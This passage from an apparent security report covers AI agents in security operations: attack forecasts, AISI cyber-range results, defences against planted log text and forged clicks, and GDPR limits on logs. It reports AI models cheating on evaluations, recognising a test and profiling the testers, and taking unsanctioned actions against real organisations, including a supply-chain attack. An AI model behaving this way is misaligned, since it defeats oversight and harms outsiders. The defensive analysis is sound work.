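A spot check could easily have missed the problem, because the program predicted 95% for forged structure in summaries with no defence, close to the real model's 96%. But the program underestimated how well forged structure would keep working once defences were added. A SOC that relied on it would have spent money to block orders that the model already ignored, and would have trusted its defences too much against forged structure that still worked.

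Age explains only part of the gap, because the program was also much simpler than a language model. Pandey and Bhujang conclude that such simulations can suggest hypotheses but are not evidence that a model is robust. The same caution applies to their own 11.8%, which comes from one superseded model at one point in time.

Forecasts of what attackers' models can do have instead been too low. AISI estimates how long a cybersecurity task a model can complete by itself, measured by the time human experts need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the slower pace and 5.9 at the faster one. Newer models then exceeded the faster trend as well.

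### Seven months of cyber-range results

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. The results below cover April to December 2026.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: a small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
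| Cooling Tower: an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a test range that requires a 32-step attack along a route AISI planted. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, which AISI took as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports later results on The Last Ones and on another range, Cooling Tower. Successful runs on The Last Ones rose from three in ten to six in ten, which could be chance, but a model also solved Cooling Tower,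 which none had done before.

Zero Energy had no planted route, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest range so far. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

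The test also favoured the attacker in several ways, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A set-up mistake gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. It had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding.

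The range therefore left out the SOC, so it is unknown whether analysts, or an agent working for them, would have spotted the intruder during those 15 hours. AISI nonetheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because models may do better with more time or different prompting. It noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with either.

A model's results on one test are also a poor guide to its results on another. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in a set based on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. An assessor who had seen only the Elite result might have expected a hardened network to withstand attack.

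The range results change two assumptions in a defender's risk assessment, the number of attempts and the attacker's position. When a full attack on a hardened network costs $168, an attacker can afford to try many companies, or one company many times. An assessment of the login agent might also assume that an attacker can write only in fields open to outsiders, such as the attempted user name. An intruder who is already inside, as the models in effect were on Zero Energy, can also write command lines and file names, and some of the stories that misled Canale's triage models were in such fields. The assessor should therefore do the assessment twice, once for an outsider and once for an intruder who is already inside. AISI plans to split its own next test in the same way.

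Peter Haigh writes in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of AI models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice to IT teams as exposing less to the internet and installing security updates within hours. The principle of limiting exposure also suggests disconnecting an agent from any tool or outside source of text it does not need.

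### Controls that last

One response to this pace is to rely on controls that work whatever the latest attack looks like. Much of what the NCSC has said in public supports that view. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, says the danger comes from weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find at scale, not from new kinds of attack invented by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, and added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). On this view, organisations need the same basic controls as before, but AI leaves them less room for error if they neglect those controls.

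For the login agent, the lasting controls include narrow permissions, limits on what it can lock, single-purpose credentials, and rules that send risky alerts to a person, because none of these depends on recognising a particular text. Canale's fixed rules, for example, would have sent the same number of attacks to analysts even with a better-written story.

Zero Energy is strong evidence that good practice on paper is not enough. AISI followed many standard defensive practices, and the models still got through. A set-up mistake also left the network different from its design, despite five months of expert work and a design review, and an assessor who had read only the design would not have known. The forged click in Claude for Chrome shows a similar gap between how a control is meant to work and how it does. Asking a person to click before a task starts is sensible, but the software accepted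 a click from anyone.

A supporter of lasting controls can fairly reply that AISI tested some of the strongest models available with their safeguards off, while the attackers the NCSC currently sees mostly use cheap open models or illegally resold access. But AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. Those dates are a reason to plan, but they are not a forecast, because AISI cautions that the gap does not predict whether open models will reproduce the most recent jumps in performance.

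### Tests that repeat

The alternative is to treat an assessment as valid only until something relevant changes. Four kinds of change should reopen it.

| Trigger | What may have changed | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or version | Its response to every kind of planted text, and its ordinary errors | Saved test cases, with and without planted text |
| A new tool or connector | The routes by which text gets in and data gets out | Who can write what the tool returns, and how it verifies requests |
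| A new permission | The worst possible harm | The harm estimate and the caps on the action |
| A published attack | The likelihood of success by one route | The same method, rewritten for the SOC's own logs |

A new version of a model should trigger a reassessment even if the model's name stays the same. Both versions of Claude Mythos Preview had the same name, but only the newer one solved Cooling Tower. A SOC that buys its agent from a vendor may not learn of such a change unless the contract requires notice. As a fallback, the SOC can rerun a few saved cases each month, which takes little effort but can detect only large changes.

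Every retest should also include the same cases without planted text, as Canale's did, so the SOC can tell a successful attack from the new version's ordinary errors.

A new permission is the easiest trigger to handle, because the SOC decides when to grant one. Suppose the SOC wants the login agent to lock administrators' accounts as well. The assessor can see without a new attack test that the worst result would change from five employees losing an hour's work to an intruder locking out the people who could stop the attack. The assessor can refuse the permission for that reason alone, even if the measured success rate of attacks is low.

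Lasting controls limit how much harm an attack can do, while repeated tests show whether those controls still work and whether attacks have become more likely to succeed. A SOC that cannot do both should begin with the controls, because its likelihood estimates will sometimes be out of date even with repeated tests.

### Reference documents and how they change

Organisations seldom write an assessment from nothing. They start from published frameworks and lists of attacks, which age as well.

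NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies the institute's general cybersecurity framework to AI. In it, Megas and colleagues cover securing AI systems, using AI for defence and thwarting attacks that use AI, so an assessor can use it to assess the attackers as well as the agent. NIST published the Profile as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It published the final *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) in August, and still listed the Profile as a draft alongside it.

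Participants at a second workshop, in January 2026, discussed the draft. NIST's report on the workshop lists the Profile's stability over time as a key theme, along with AI attack surfaces and the need for consistent terms. Stability is useful because a company that has matched its controls to the Profile has to redo some of that work whenever the Profile changes. But a text that stays the same for years may omit the tools and attacks that matter most. NIST then held a series of online sessions to refine the Profile. It is also writing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems.

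The newest of these documents, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), is a taxonomy that names and classifies attacks. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. It builds on an earlier NIST series and has a year in its number, as an edition would. According to NIST's announcement (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks against agents and has a new index of them. A SOC can use the draft to check its list of routes for gaps, and the taxonomy's shared terms make it easier to see which route a newly published attack concerns. The draft may change after the comment period, so a SOC that cites it should record the version.

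Two organisations outside government update their lists of threats to AI systems in different ways. The US non-profit research organisation MITRE runs ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. MITRE adds to it over time and issues numbered releases. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes its ten main risks for language-model applications in separate editions. It released the first in 2023 and the edition labelled 2025 in November 2024, and prompt injection ranked first in both.

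These practices suit different parts of an assessment. ATLAS is the more useful source of triggers, since it can add a new technique without waiting for a whole edition. OWASP's lists change less often and work better as a checklist for people who do not follow the field. Prompt injection kept its place on them, which supports the case for lasting controls, but the attacks within a category can change completely, as the failure of override orders shows. The Profile is the document to use for assigning responsibilities within the organisation, and frequent changes to it would be the most disruptive.

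Anyone looking for NIST's current work also has to search for both "artificial intelligence" and "superintelligence", along with their abbreviations. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Recent titles on NIST's site include *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, and the announcement of the taxonomy uses "Agentic SI Systems" for what earlier documents called AI agents. The new wording does not change what NIST is writing about, although "superintelligence" elsewhere usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. The taxonomy's keywords still include "artificial intelligence".

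### What retesting costs and misses

Running a test often takes fewer resources than preparing it. Twelve runs on the Zero Energy range at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price would cost about $2,000, while building it took five months. For the login agent, most of the cost would likewise come from realistic logs, correct answers for each case and people who can write convincing attacks. A SOC can reuse the logs and answers but has to update the attacks.

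Small tests are cheap but give weak assurance. Suppose a SOC tries 40 planted texts on a new version and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be about 7%, because at that rate all 40 would fail about one time in twenty. At a 7% rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have more than a 75% chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that the attacker's chance over 20 attempts is below 10%, the SOC would need about 570 failures in a row, separately for each kind of text and each task. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, which saves money by continuing to test where the results are uncertain and stopping where they are precise enough.

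Spending too little on each run can distort the result. AISI found that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A SOC that tests with a weak attacker on a small budget may conclude that its agent is safe when it is only safe from that attacker. Tests that use fixed texts can mislead in the same way, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's different results in *LogJack* and against Tenet Security showed.

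In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may not reflect the skill that a test was meant to measure. If an agent can recognise a test, its behaviour there may also be a poor guide to its behaviour on real alerts. One agent that AISI ran in an isolated test environment identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

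Retesting has risks of its own. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, agents that AISI was testing took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, and changed the security of its test environment. A SOC should therefore test its agent on a copy of its systems, without working credentials or an open connection to the internet. This protects outsiders, but the copy differs from the live system in its credentials and connectors, which are two of the five routes an attacker could use. The SOC has to check those two separately, for example by trying the agent's real key on an action the key should not allow.

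## Arguments for wide security monitoring and for collecting less personal data

A risk assessment of the login agent deals mainly with attackers. But even if no attacker reaches the agent, employers may learn things from the records it reads about their employees that have nothing to do with security. This risk grows as a SOC collects more data and keeps it longer. Security teams tend to want more data for longer, while data-protection authorities tend to want less.

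### The case for collecting widely

Intruders often go unnoticed for longer than a company keeps its logs. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures dwell time, the number of days from an intruder's arrival until the victim discovers the intrusion. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 a year earlier. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans had taken IT jobs under false identities. Some intruders who used the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed for nearly 400 days.

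If a company deletes its logs after 90 days and discovers a spy 122 days after the break-in, it has lost the records of the first 32 days. Those records are the most likely to show how the spy got in, and without them the company can't be sure that it has fixed the weakness the spy used. Kutscher therefore recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days.

Investigators also can't tell in advance which records they will need. In 2023, intruders read email that Microsoft hosted for several US government agencies. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found that the State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid for a more detailed log, which recorded when someone accessed a message. Before the breach, recording every message an employee opens might well have looked excessive. Microsoft later gave more customers such logs. According to Enterprise Security Tech, they now cover emails accessed,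 emails sent and users' searches in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's document storage services.

Weak monitoring harms privacy too, since an intruder in a mail system can read everyone's messages. Logs also help limit the damage afterwards. In the Lisbon case, a log of opened messages would show whether the intruder had read twelve emails or the whole mailbox, and so which customers and colleagues the company should warn. France's data-protection authority, CNIL, accepts this argument in its recommendation on logging, *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021), where it treats logs as one way to meet the legal duty to keep personal data secure.

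US federal policy also favours broad coverage. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, Vought (2026) instructs civilian agencies to collect logs that identify who performed an operation, which data they opened, changed or destroyed, and who gained new privileges. In August 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published guidance to accompany this memorandum. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reduces the guidance to one test, whether an organisation can use its logs to catch an attack and reconstruct it afterwards. CISA encourages operators of critical infrastructure to apply the same test.

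Mandiant's figures support keeping some logs longer, but are weaker evidence for watching employees more closely. Mandiant attributes the rise in the median largely to intruders who hid in edge devices, such as routers and the gateways staff use to connect from home. These devices typically lack the monitoring that laptops and servers have. Their logs contain some personal data, including who connected and when, but far less than a mailbox does. Mandiant's figures also cover only the incidents it investigates, and Google sells log storage and security software.

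### The case for restraint

A security log can reveal a lot about someone even if it contains no messages. DNS queries may show that an employee looked up a cancer clinic, a trade union or a mosque, and login times show who works at night. Microsoft's expanded logs could record a search for "parental leave" by someone who has not yet told a manager. CNIL warns that logs reveal how people behave at work, and recommends that organisations collect log data in proportion to the sensitivity of the system being protected.

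A large store of logs is also worth stealing. It can reveal which accounts belong to administrators and when their owners are usually away, and it may contain passwords that people typed into the wrong field. CNIL recommends limiting how long logs are kept, partly because attackers could target a large volume of logs, or the organisation could be tempted to use them for other purposes. CNIL gives no figures on how often either happens.

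Until recently, the time it took to read employees' records gave employees some protection. If a company's 2,000 employees each send or receive 50 emails a day, the company handles 100,000 messages. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 278 hours to read one day's mail. A model can read all of it, and a manager could then ask in plain English which employees seem to be looking for another job, without the company collecting any new data. CNIL says that reusing security logs for other purposes would probably breach the rule that organisations should use data only for the purpose for which they collected it. It suggests that everyone with access sign a code of acceptable use, but the code only works if the company enforces it.

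Research on workplace monitoring gives reasons to doubt that companies will respect workers' data rights. FES's *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, a study of ten EU countries for a German foundation close to the Social Democrats, finds that these rights are widely underenforced. The full report, FES's *Worker Data Rights*, adds that privacy law relies on individuals to assert their rights, which protects them weakly against an employer with power over them, and argues for collective oversight in addition to individual rights. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once*, a legal commentary, says that workers cannot control how their data moves through systems they cannot see.

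### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not forbid security monitoring but regulates it through several provisions.

| Provision | Rule | Consequence for a SOC |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(1)(f) | A company may process personal data for a legitimate interest unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh it | The company has to weigh its security needs against employees' privacy |
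| Recital 49 | Network security is a legitimate interest where the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate" | Security is a valid aim, but does not justify every method |
| Article 5(1)(b) | Data collected for one purpose may not serve an incompatible one | A manager can't freely use security logs to judge performance |
| Article 5(1)(c) | Minimisation: data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs | Each type of log needs a reason |
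| Article 5(1)(e) | Storage limitation: identifiable data may stay only as long as the purpose requires | The company must justify its own period, because the GDPR gives no number |
| Article 32 | Security must match the risk | The duty supports monitoring, and it also applies to the logs themselves |
| Article 35 | The organisation must assess the impact before starting processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people | Systematic monitoring of staff will often need an assessment |

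Recital 49 establishes only that the company has a valid aim, which is the first part of the legitimate-interest test. The company still has to show that it needs the data and that employees' interests do not outweigh its own. Recitals help interpret EU law but do not create separate permissions. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks, so a ministry's SOC needs another legal basis, such as a task in the public interest.

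Article 9 of the GDPR sets a stricter rule for data about health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and a few other subjects. To process such data, an organisation also needs one of the exceptions listed in that article, and network security is not among them. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection can cover data that reveals such a fact only by inference. On a strict reading, a DNS query for a cancer clinic could count as health data.

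The impact assessment under Article 35 has to describe the processing, test whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. Guidelines that EU data-protection authorities adopted in 2017 list signs of high risk, and two of them are normally enough to require an assessment. The signs include systematic monitoring and the involvement of vulnerable people, including employees. A SOC that monitors staff usually shows both.

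The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the Commission wanted to take pseudonymised data, in which tokens replace identifiers, out of the law's scope. That could have removed many restrictions on SOC logs that use tokens in place of user names.

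The member states rejected the new definition of personal data in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the EU's data-protection supervisor had warned that the definition would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data." The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February, and the institutions will then negotiate the final text.

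Other parts of the Commission's proposal would affect a SOC's duties more directly. According to Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus*, companies would have to report only data breaches likely to create a high risk for people. The article also warns that employers would have more room to refuse workers' requests for their own data. Mondaq's *The European Commission's Digital Package* says the proposal would clarify when a company needs an impact assessment. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the changes would weaken employees' data rights. A SOC should follow the existing rules until a change becomes law.

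### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places many of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that can put a system in this class, and two of them could apply to a SOC.

One high-risk category in Annex III of the EU AI Act is the use of AI as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Under Recital 55, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components. A triage agent at an electricity company therefore does not become high-risk just because it protects the grid's computers. The exclusion would not cover an agent that also controlled the flow of electricity, and it does not remove a security tool from any other category in Annex III.

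The other category is employment, which includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour at work, or to make decisions about promotion and dismissal. An agent that decides whether a login came from a thief does neither. Microsoft's agent for insider-risk alerts is closer to this category because it ranks alerts about what employees do with files. Its supporters could argue that it assesses the danger to data, not the quality of someone's work. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems.

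Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, so an employer can change the classification. If a company uses a security agent that is not high-risk to evaluate staff, the company may take on the legal duties of the system's provider.

The Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically while they run. The provider and the organisation that uses the system must each keep the records they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. These records are the AI system's own audit logs, so the Act does not require a SOC to keep its login or firewall logs for six months.

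The duties for Annex III systems do not yet apply. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay does not affect the GDPR, which already applies to any agent that reads employees' personal data.

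### How long to keep security logs

CNIL and the US government recommend keeping logs for similar periods, but CNIL treats a year as a normal upper limit while the US government treats it as a minimum.

| | CNIL's recommendation (2021) | US federal memorandum (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who and what it covers | Public and private organisations; logs of what users do in applications | Civilian federal agencies; logs from all their information systems |
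| Legal force | Advice on complying with the law | Binding on the agencies |
| Normal period | 6 to 12 months | At least 6 months searchable and 12 months retrievable |
| Longer storage | Needs a documented reason; up to three years in common cases of internal control | Allowed, and other record-keeping rules may require it |

In the US memorandum, detection tools can use "searchable" logs immediately, while "retrievable" logs may first have to be restored from an archive. An organisation that kept its logs for exactly a year, and kept them searchable for the first six months, would satisfy both sets of figures.

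The current American rule replaced *M-21-31*, a 2021 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) that required agencies to keep logs for 30 months, according to Splunk's *M-26-14*. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that 20 of 23 agencies missed a deadline under the old rule. Vought writes that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. His reasons were practical, but the new rule also means that agencies store less personal data.

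The new memorandum is inconsistent about how long logs must remain searchable. Its baseline requires six months, but the level that agencies must reach within 320 days of CISA's guidance requires only three. Agencies should plan for six months to be sure of meeting both requirements.

CNIL's advice is older and not binding, but the GDPR duties behind it remain in force. The advice also does not cover perimeter logs, which come from dedicated equipment rather than an application. Many logs from the edge devices that BRICKSTORM infected would be perimeter logs, so they are subject to the GDPR's general rules but not to CNIL's suggested retention period.

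Even a year of logs would miss up to the first five weeks of an intrusion that lasted nearly 400 days. CNIL accepts longer storage for analysis after an attack if the organisation documents why the longer period is needed. It does not accept the time limit for prosecuting misuse of data as a sufficient reason by itself.

On this evidence, keeping every log for the same period is hard to justify. A company could keep logs of administrators' actions on its routers for two years, because long intrusions on routers have gone undetected, and delete logs of employees' document searches after six months. The router logs cover a few people acting in an official role, while the search logs describe all employees' daily work.

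### An agent that reads employees' email

The rules become more demanding when a model reads the content of messages. Suppose an employee in Lisbon reports an email asking the company to pay an invoice into a new bank account. An agent investigating it could have access to any of the following:

| What the agent reads | Why the SOC might need it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The reported email | To judge whether it is phishing | The email may contain personal data about other people |
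| Senders and links in all mailboxes | To find other copies | The search covers every employee, though it reads little content |
| An employee's replies to the attacker | To learn what the employee disclosed | The replies may contain private information |
| The whole mailbox of anyone who replied | To look for further signs of an intrusion | Most of the messages have nothing to do with the attack |
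| Every message as it arrives | To find phishing that nobody reported | Constant monitoring of all staff |

A private company would normally rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis. Consent is a poor alternative because employees can seldom refuse their employer freely. Preventing fraud and stolen accounts is clearly a valid aim, so the test depends on how much access the agent needs. It can't judge the reported email without reading it. Searching for the same sender or link elsewhere is also easy to defend. To find out what an employee told the attacker, the agent needs only the messages between them, not the employee's messages to a doctor or a union representative. It should open the rest of the mailbox only if there are signs that the attacker got into the account.

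The case for having a model read every message is harder to judge. Supporters can fairly point out that mail filters have scanned all incoming messages for years. However, a traditional filter mainly returns a score, while a model can also summarise the message, store notes about it and answer later questions. The extra benefit of using a model is uncertain. Email phishing started only 6% of the intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 data, compared with 11% for voice phishing. Kutscher credits better automatic controls for the fall in email phishing, so the share may be low because scanning works. A more intrusive system would also have fewer attacks left to prevent.

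Courts have allowed employers to read work email within limits. Derriennic (2024), a newsletter from a French law firm, describes an appeal ruling that emails are personal data but that an employer may presume messages on its own systems to be professional. The employer may open them without the employee present unless the employee has identified them as personal. The court considered the emails in that case lawful evidence even though the mailboxes were still open more than six months after their users had left the company.

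That ruling concerned former employees' mailboxes and did not decide whether software may read everyone's mail every day. It also creates a practical problem, because if an agent skips every message with "personal" in the subject line, an attacker can add the word to avoid detection. The agent should instead respect a mark that only the employee can set, such as a private folder.

The European Court of Human Rights set broader limits in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company had dismissed an employee after reading private messages on a chat account that the employee had opened for work. The court ruled that Romania had failed to protect the employee's private life. Romanian judges had not properly examined whether the company had warned the employee about the extent of the monitoring, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

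The company in Lisbon should therefore tell staff what the agent will read, and when, before switching it on. It should also carry out an impact assessment and decide in advance what happens when the agent finds something unrelated to security, such as an email about a job interview. There is no security reason for the agent to report the interview to a manager. Training the supplier's model on the messages would be a separate purpose and would need its own legal basis. Rudl reports that the member states want to allow AI training on personal data under legitimate interest, with a right to object, but that proposal is not yet law.

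The agent is unlikely to be high-risk under the AI Act while it only investigates phishing. That could change if the company used the agent's findings to score employees by how often they clicked on phishing links, then gave the scores to their managers for appraisals.

Security is another reason to limit the agent's access. If an attacker uses a phishing email to take control of an agent that can search every mailbox and send data outside the company, the attacker may get the correspondence the agent was supposed to protect.

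### What the sides still dispute

Agreement on the law would not settle the dispute, because "necessary" and "proportionate" do not specify how many days to keep logs or which fields to record. Supporters of wide collection want logs that cover a spy who stays for a year, while supporters of restraint point out that in about half of Mandiant's cases the intruder was present for two weeks or less. A year of logs contains about four times as much information about each employee as 90 days of logs, and every employee is exposed whether or not an intruder ever arrives. Mandiant's figures measure how long intruders stay, but not how often an older log changed the outcome of an investigation. Counting those cases would help settle the dispute more than another estimate of how long intruders stay.

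The sides also disagree about how intrusive it is for a machine to read a message that no person sees. Under the GDPR, automated reading is still processing of personal data, so the company has to justify it, but the law does not settle how serious an intrusion it is. A model that checks a link and stores nothing intrudes less than an analyst who reads the whole email. If the model keeps a searchable summary, however, the employee may be worse off than with the analyst, because the analyst would probably forget the message within a week.

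The deepest disagreement is over whether rules on use can replace limits on collection. A SOC manager can offer to collect everything but allow searches only for security incidents, which would preserve the evidence for an investigation nobody can foresee. Critics reply that the company can change the rule later, but it cannot misuse data it never collected. The FES study's finding on weak enforcement supports the critics, at least for message content. Employees would have more reason to accept the manager's offer if the company kept a reliable record of what the model searched and let someone outside the SOC inspect it.

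## Whether monitoring can work with less personal data

Besides collecting everything or very little, a SOC can change its records so that they reveal less about people. Software can remove or disguise identifying details before an analyst or a model reads an entry, and restore them only when an investigation needs them. How much this weakens detection depends on which details change and what replaces them.

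### The Singapore login without a name

The email service's entry for the 10:14 login might contain the invented values in the middle column below. Software changes two of them before a model reads the entry.

| Field | Original entry | Model's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:14 | 10:14 |
| Account | m.costa | USER_7d41c9 |
| Network address | 203.0.113.77 | IP_e20b58 |
| Country of the address | Singapore | Singapore |
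| Outcome | Success | Success |

The two tokens come from a keyed hash. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and there is no practical way to run the function backwards. A keyed hash also uses a secret key, so only someone with the key can work out which token belongs to which name. This is pseudonymisation because the company can still link a token to an employee, but only with information it holds separately.

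The 09:30 login in Lisbon used the same account, so it gets the same token. The SIEM can detect that USER_7d41c9 logged in from two distant countries within 44 minutes, and the alert fires without a name. But the address token does not reveal a country, so software has to look up the country and check the address against databases of known threats before replacing the address with a token.

An unkeyed hash would give little protection. An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number, so there are only 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values. A thief could hash every one and compare the results with the stolen tokens, which would take about four seconds at a billion attempts per second. User names are even easier to guess with a staff list. *AnonLFI 2.0* (Kapelinski, Lautert and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that prepares incident reports for analysis. The first version used an unkeyed hash, and the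 second version added a key.

A key does not stop every attack. An outsider could enter a known user name in the login form, later steal the log, and use the time of the attempt to find that account's token.

Replacing the whole user-name field also removes any text an attacker planted there, as AIOpsShield's placeholders do. A program that removes only names and numbers from the field would leave a planted sentence in place.

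### What each measure keeps and loses

| Measure | What the analyst can still do | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a field | Use all the other fields | Every rule or link that needs the field |
| Pseudonymisation | Follow one account or machine through the logs | Meaning in the original value, such as a job role or a network |
| Encrypting selected fields | Search the open fields, and unlock the others for a case | Quick searches across the locked fields |
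| Showing identities only after an alert | Judge the behaviour | Knowledge about the person, and some time |
| Shorter retention | Investigate recent events in full | The start of a long intrusion |
| Statistics with differential privacy | Follow trends across many people | Individual events |

### Which fields a detector needs

Removing a field from monitoring data can greatly reduce detection or have no effect on it. *Evaluating the Utility of Anonymized Network Traces for Intrusion Detection*, a 2007 study, altered one field at a time in recorded network traffic and counted a detector's alerts. The detector raised 81 alerts of 19 types without the checksum, but only 5 alerts of 3 types without the TCP flags, which mark the stages of a connection. Removing the source port produced 922,171 alerts. None of these fields names anyone, so a SOC that deleted them to protect privacy could weaken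 detection and gain almost no privacy.

Network addresses are a harder case because they can identify people but also help detectors find attacks. *Towards a Privacy-preserving Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection in Data Distribution Services* (2021) tested detectors on traffic between connected devices with the source and destination addresses removed. One detector still found 90% of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic, but a combination of detectors found only 60% of attacks overall.

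Such figures may overstate the loss. In a research dataset, the attacks often come from a few machines, so a detector can score well by memorising their addresses, which would not help against a new attacker. *A Case Study on Using Deep Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2019) found that removing addresses hurt detection considerably on a 2012 dataset but only slightly on a 2017 one. Keeping the first three of the four numbers in each address worked about as well as keeping all four, while hiding each machine among as many as 256.

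Shortened addresses did worse in an older study of a different task. Burkhart, Brauckhoff and May (2008), in *On the Utility of Anonymized Flow Traces for Anomaly Detection*, looked for large-scale anomalies in three weeks of traffic from a medium-sized backbone network. Every anonymization method they tried weakened detection except prefix-preserving permutation. This method replaces each address, but addresses that begin with the same binary digits get substitutes that also share their first digits, so analysts can still tell which machines belong to one network. However, someone who identifies one machine also learns something about its neighbours.

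There is less evidence on log fields other than network addresses. *SDLog* (2025) notes that research on anonymising logs has focused on these addresses, although user names, file names and other fields can also identify people.

### Encrypting fields and revealing names later

If tokens never change, anyone who copies the logs can follow one person for months. *Proteus* (Goutam, Kippen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for logs on Android phones. The system replaces each identifier with a keyed hash, then encrypts the result with a key that changes daily, so a thief cannot match one day's entries with the next day's. An investigator who needs logs from a certain week receives access to that week, which reveals the stable tokens but not the identifiers they replaced.

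The encryption added little overhead, with a median of 0.2 milliseconds per message on real phones and 2.41% more storage for 30.3 million log entries. Those figures do not measure its effect on detection. A rule that compares two logins by one account needs the keys for that day, so the detection software must have them. Analysts can no longer search everyone's history on a hunch, which is also the kind of search that worries employees.

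Someone has to decide when to reveal a name. Because nearly all alerts are false, revealing names only when an analyst escalates an alert would protect many more people than revealing them at every alert. AnonLFI 2.0 restores identities through a separate program that requires the secret key and records each use.

Until then, the analyst cannot use personal knowledge, such as having heard that the employee was flying to Singapore. Software could supply some of this information without revealing a name, for example by checking the login against the company's travel bookings and reporting only whether the employee had a trip to Singapore booked.

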